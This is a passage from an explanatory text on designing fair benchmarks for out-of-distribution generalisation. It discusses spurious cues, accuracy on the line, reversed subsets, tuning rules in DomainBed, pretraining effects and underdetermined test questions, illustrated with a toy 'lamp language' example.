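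Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers removed one element at a time from a large database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so for 68%. Removing all crystals with a particular symmetry made even less difference. A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry, so the training set still contained crystals very similar to the removed ones.

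Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute, such as the elements in a material, is distributed differently than in the training data. It is representationally OOD if its examples lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation of materials. They identified such examples by projecting the representations onto a plane and measuring how densely the training data surrounded each test point. The rows of this table come from several databases and two kinds of representation.

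| Materials removed from training | Share of them inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Those with any element from the fifth period of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those with magnesium | 76% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% |
| Those with hydrogen | 13% |

Success on materials with five or more elements shows interpolation at most, because 92% of these materials lie inside the training region and simple decision trees can predict them too. Other researchers had presented this success as an ability that emerges in large deep learning models.

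The distinction also matters for predicting whether more data will help. Errors inside the region fell as the training set grew, but those outside it fell only slightly or even rose. The error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials.

As in the identity test, coverage depends on the model's input representation. One-hot codes for the elements rule out generalisation to a new element, but if the representation includes properties such as electronegativity, a missing element can lie between known ones. With such a representation, a model trained on about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals predicted materials with a left-out metal at an R² of 0.87 to 0.93.

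Li and colleagues want more tests outside the training region because they consider only those truly demanding. But a designer can't tell from low coverage alone whether a question is hard or unanswerable. In their analysis, the relation between chemistry and energy for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen differs drastically from that for other elements. A test on these three elements may require unsupported extrapolation unless the designer states an assumption that connects them to the rest.

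### Spurious cues that still work in the test

A test can also be too easy because a cue that should mislead the system still works. Suppose the lamp commands now arrive by radio, each with one modifier. Reception is so poor that even a perfect listener recognises the modifier only 80% of the time. In training, one operator sends 90% of the "twice" commands and another sends 90% of the "stop" commands. The operator's voice then predicts the modifier better than the sound of the word does.

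Let m be the share of answers in which a network follows the voice rather than the word, and let q be the share of test commands in which the voice indicates the right modifier. Then

accuracy on the training distribution = 0.80 + 0.10 · m

accuracy in the test = 0.80 + (q − 0.80) · m.

| How often the voice is right in the test (q) | Test accuracy if the network follows the word | Test accuracy if it follows the voice |
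|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% |

In the first row, the voice is less reliable than in training, but following it still helps. The networks that depend on it most score best on both distributions. A designer might conclude from these scores that spurious cues do no harm.

Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have higher accuracy in the test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the association between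 the cue and the answer must reverse in the test or its signal must become weak enough compared with the noise. In the radio example, q must fall below 80%.

Accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it doesn't meet them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for this purpose. They audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS.

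Stanford HAI gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Images from a second hospital won't expose this if its patients have tubes as well. A better test would use images of untreated patients. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break associations that normally hold.

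A test that doesn't show accuracy on the line isn't necessarily a good one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A test can also meet the conditions and still be unfair. It would be unfair if the voices swapped roles in the test without any hint in training, as the colours do in the pooled version of Colored MNIST. Training records from two days could then provide the hint if the voices' reliability differed between the days, as Colored MNIST's two training environments do when they are kept separate.

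### Reversals hidden in an average

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall while a large part of it shows the opposite, with models that are more accurate in distribution being less accurate out of distribution. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such inverse relations on real benchmarks and argued that a bias in earlier studies could have hidden them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for them within a test set.

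They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with accuracy on the training distribution. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

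| Dataset | Test examples | Subset with a reversed relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
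| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so small samples alone don't explain the reversal. General difficulty doesn't explain it either, because the correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. The result also held, though less strongly, when the selection and checking models had different kinds of architecture.

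Identifying the responsible cue is harder. In the wildlife pictures, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. But when the researchers had AI models describe such differences, the results were inconsistent. Wrong labels could contribute too, because a model that recognises more objects will also disagree with more of the wrong labels. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the labels before blaming a spurious cue.

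Some researchers would object that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on average. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to predict average accuracy at a similar hospital. But the models that are more accurate on average do worse for some patients, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results on such subsets alongside the average.

### Rules for tuning

Developers can make a fair test misleading by tuning their systems on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a network on the lamp language, and each has a 50% chance of answering each of 32 test questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one version gets 21 or more right is about 68%. Reporting only the best version would then suggest an accuracy of 66% or more, though the true accuracy of every version is 50%.

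The developer could hold back some training commands and choose the version that does best on those. But in the repaired draft, each pattern with two modifiers occurs only once in training. Holding back "amber stop twice" removes the only evidence about that pattern, so the tuning question becomes unfair. The designer should move a second command of each pattern into the training set, which leaves 32 for the test. The developer can then hold back one command of each pattern, choose the settings, and retrain on all 38 training commands.

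Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem for image classifiers that train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then face a new one, such as sketches. They argue that choosing a model's settings is itself a learning problem and needs its own assumption about how the test relates to the training data. A method that doesn't specify how to choose its settings is therefore incomplete. DomainBed, their testbed, compares three ways of choosing:

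- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings that do best on held-back examples from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain is similar to them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains without one of the training domains at a time and picks the settings that do best on the missing ones. It assumes that all domains, including the new one, come from a common source.
- **Oracle selection** uses examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark. They ask researchers to label such results and limit access to the test domain, and they allow only 20 queries per method themselves.

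The choice can determine which method looks better. The table compares plain training on the pooled data with IRM. The Colored MNIST scores are averaged over its domains, with each used as the test domain in turn.

| Selection rule | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain training, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
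| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

"Invariant Risk Minimization" introduced the Colored MNIST dataset to demonstrate its method, IRM, but IRM has a large advantage on that dataset only if developers are allowed to look at the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods. Under each selection rule, no method beat plain training's average by more than one percentage point. Plain training outperformed the best published results of specialised methods on four datasets. The researchers attribute this to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, but acknowledge that other methods might benefit from the same improvements. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) draws the lesson that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent protocols,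 and sets common rules for nine newer methods that combine several types of input.

If most of the datasets are misspecified, that could also explain the result, because a method designed to ignore spurious cues gains nothing on a test where those cues still work. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that earlier comparisons were unreliable, but weaker evidence that the specialised methods don't work as designed.

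Developers also need to know what prior knowledge they may use. One DomainBed dataset consists of rotated digits, and rotating the training images at random would expose the network to the change being tested. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule this out. They also doubt whether some of the tests are solvable, and ask why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons.

### What pretrained weights contribute

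Most image classifiers in such comparisons start with the weights of a network already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, examined how much of the test performance comes from this earlier training. They compared a network in which all weights were updated on the training domains with one in which only the last layer was updated, and which therefore relied more on the pretrained weights. The scores are for Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles.

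| Pretraining | Only the last layer changes | All layers change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Images without labels (a method called MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |

When the network was pretrained with labels, learning more from the training domains made it slightly worse on the new domain, so most of its success there must have come from ImageNet. The effect was strongest when the test images resembled ImageNet photographs, and it disappeared when the network was pretrained without labels.

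Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend that tests of out-of-distribution generalisation use models pretrained without labels or not pretrained at all. They also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains at once, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them. In their experiments, using three test domains instead of one reduced the advantage of oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

Under the new rules, RSC rose from seventh to second among ten methods, while Fishr fell from third to sixth or eighth, depending on the network. SWAD stayed first throughout. Not every change in rank means much, because in one of the new rankings second and seventh place are only 0.4 percentage points apart.

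These rules suit comparisons of methods for learning from the training domains. But as the researchers point out, a hospital that wants the best classifier should use the strongest pretraining it can get.

### Reporting by degree of support

A designer can also keep the pretrained weights and sort the test examples by how much pretraining helps with them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* for five DomainBed datasets and networks based on CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. Before any further training, they measured the similarity between each image's vector and the vector for the text of its correct label. They classed images with a similarity above 0.21 as "in-pretraining" and the others as "out-of-pretraining".

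The best recent methods did extremely well on the in-pretraining images, sometimes better than a model trained on the test domain. All methods did poorly on the remaining images, and newer methods did no better on them than older ones. A single average across both groups would have hidden this lack of progress. How close an image was to its correct label also predicted success much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image.

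The researchers also found that many of the images with the lowest closeness scores had wrong labels. They removed all images scoring below 0.15, which made up 12.4% of VLCS. No model should lose points for mislabelled images. An auditor should also treat the split of the remaining images with some caution, because it measures what CLIP has already learned, not whether the training data determine the answer. A model could therefore do poorly on the out-of-pretraining images either because the training data lack the necessary evidence or because the model fails to use it.

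In the lamp language, the designer can sort questions by the assumptions they need.

| Group | Example | What determines the answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pattern, new colour | red stop twice | Colour words are interchangeable | 32 |
| Three modifiers | red stop twice stop | The same, and modifiers treat long signals like short ones | 80 |
| Unknown modifier | red fade | Nothing | 10 |

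A network with 32, 16 and 0 correct answers in these groups has the same overall score, 39%, as one with 8, 40 and 0. The first has learned that colours are interchangeable but can't handle longer signals. The second fails most of the questions with the strongest support, which is a clearer sign of poor learning. For failures within a group, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into components to show which factors contribute to its poor performance.

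### Unfair questions on purpose

Benchmark designers have good reason to keep some questions that the training data don't settle. Outside the laboratory, a system's experience may not be sufficient for the cases it meets. A benchmark with only fair questions can't show whether a system detects when it lacks information, or whether it then guesses, declines to answer or asks for more.

The first draft of the lamp test is suitable for this purpose. Suppose a language model sees only the 30 commands with at most one modifier and then has to translate "red stop twice". "Twice" could repeat the whole signal (RWRW), the last flash (RWW) or the coloured flash (RRW). If the three seem equally likely, a guess is right a third of the time. With one point for a right answer, none for asking and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, the expected score of a guess is

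1/3 − (2/3) · c.

Asking is the better choice if c is greater than 1/2. Ordinary accuracy sets c to zero, so it always rewards guessing.

A system that always asks for clarification would get a perfect score on these questions, so the designer has to mix them with fair ones and report how often the system asks in each group. The content of its question matters too. If it asks whether "twice" also repeats the white flash, the tester can reply with the example "amber stop twice", AWAW. That example makes the command a fair question, so a wrong answer now counts against the system.

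Another acceptable response is to list every answer that fits the evidence. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proposes models that return a set of answers instead of one, aiming to guarantee good performance even in the worst unseen domain. The list should be as short as the evidence allows, since a list of every possible answer always contains the right one.

If a system must give a single answer, the report should label the result "agreement with the designer's rule on underdetermined questions" and exclude it from the main accuracy score. This result reflects the system's inductive bias rather than how well it learned, as with the agents that ran past the coin.

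Reporting a range can be more honest than reporting a single score. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates a model's worst-case average error in a new domain when the data and stated assumptions don't determine that error. Under the first draft, a network that always answers "red stop twice" with RWRW, and treats the other colours the same way, could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on these ten commands, depending on which rule is true.

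A low score on unfair questions may also be a reason to collect more data rather than look for a better model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.
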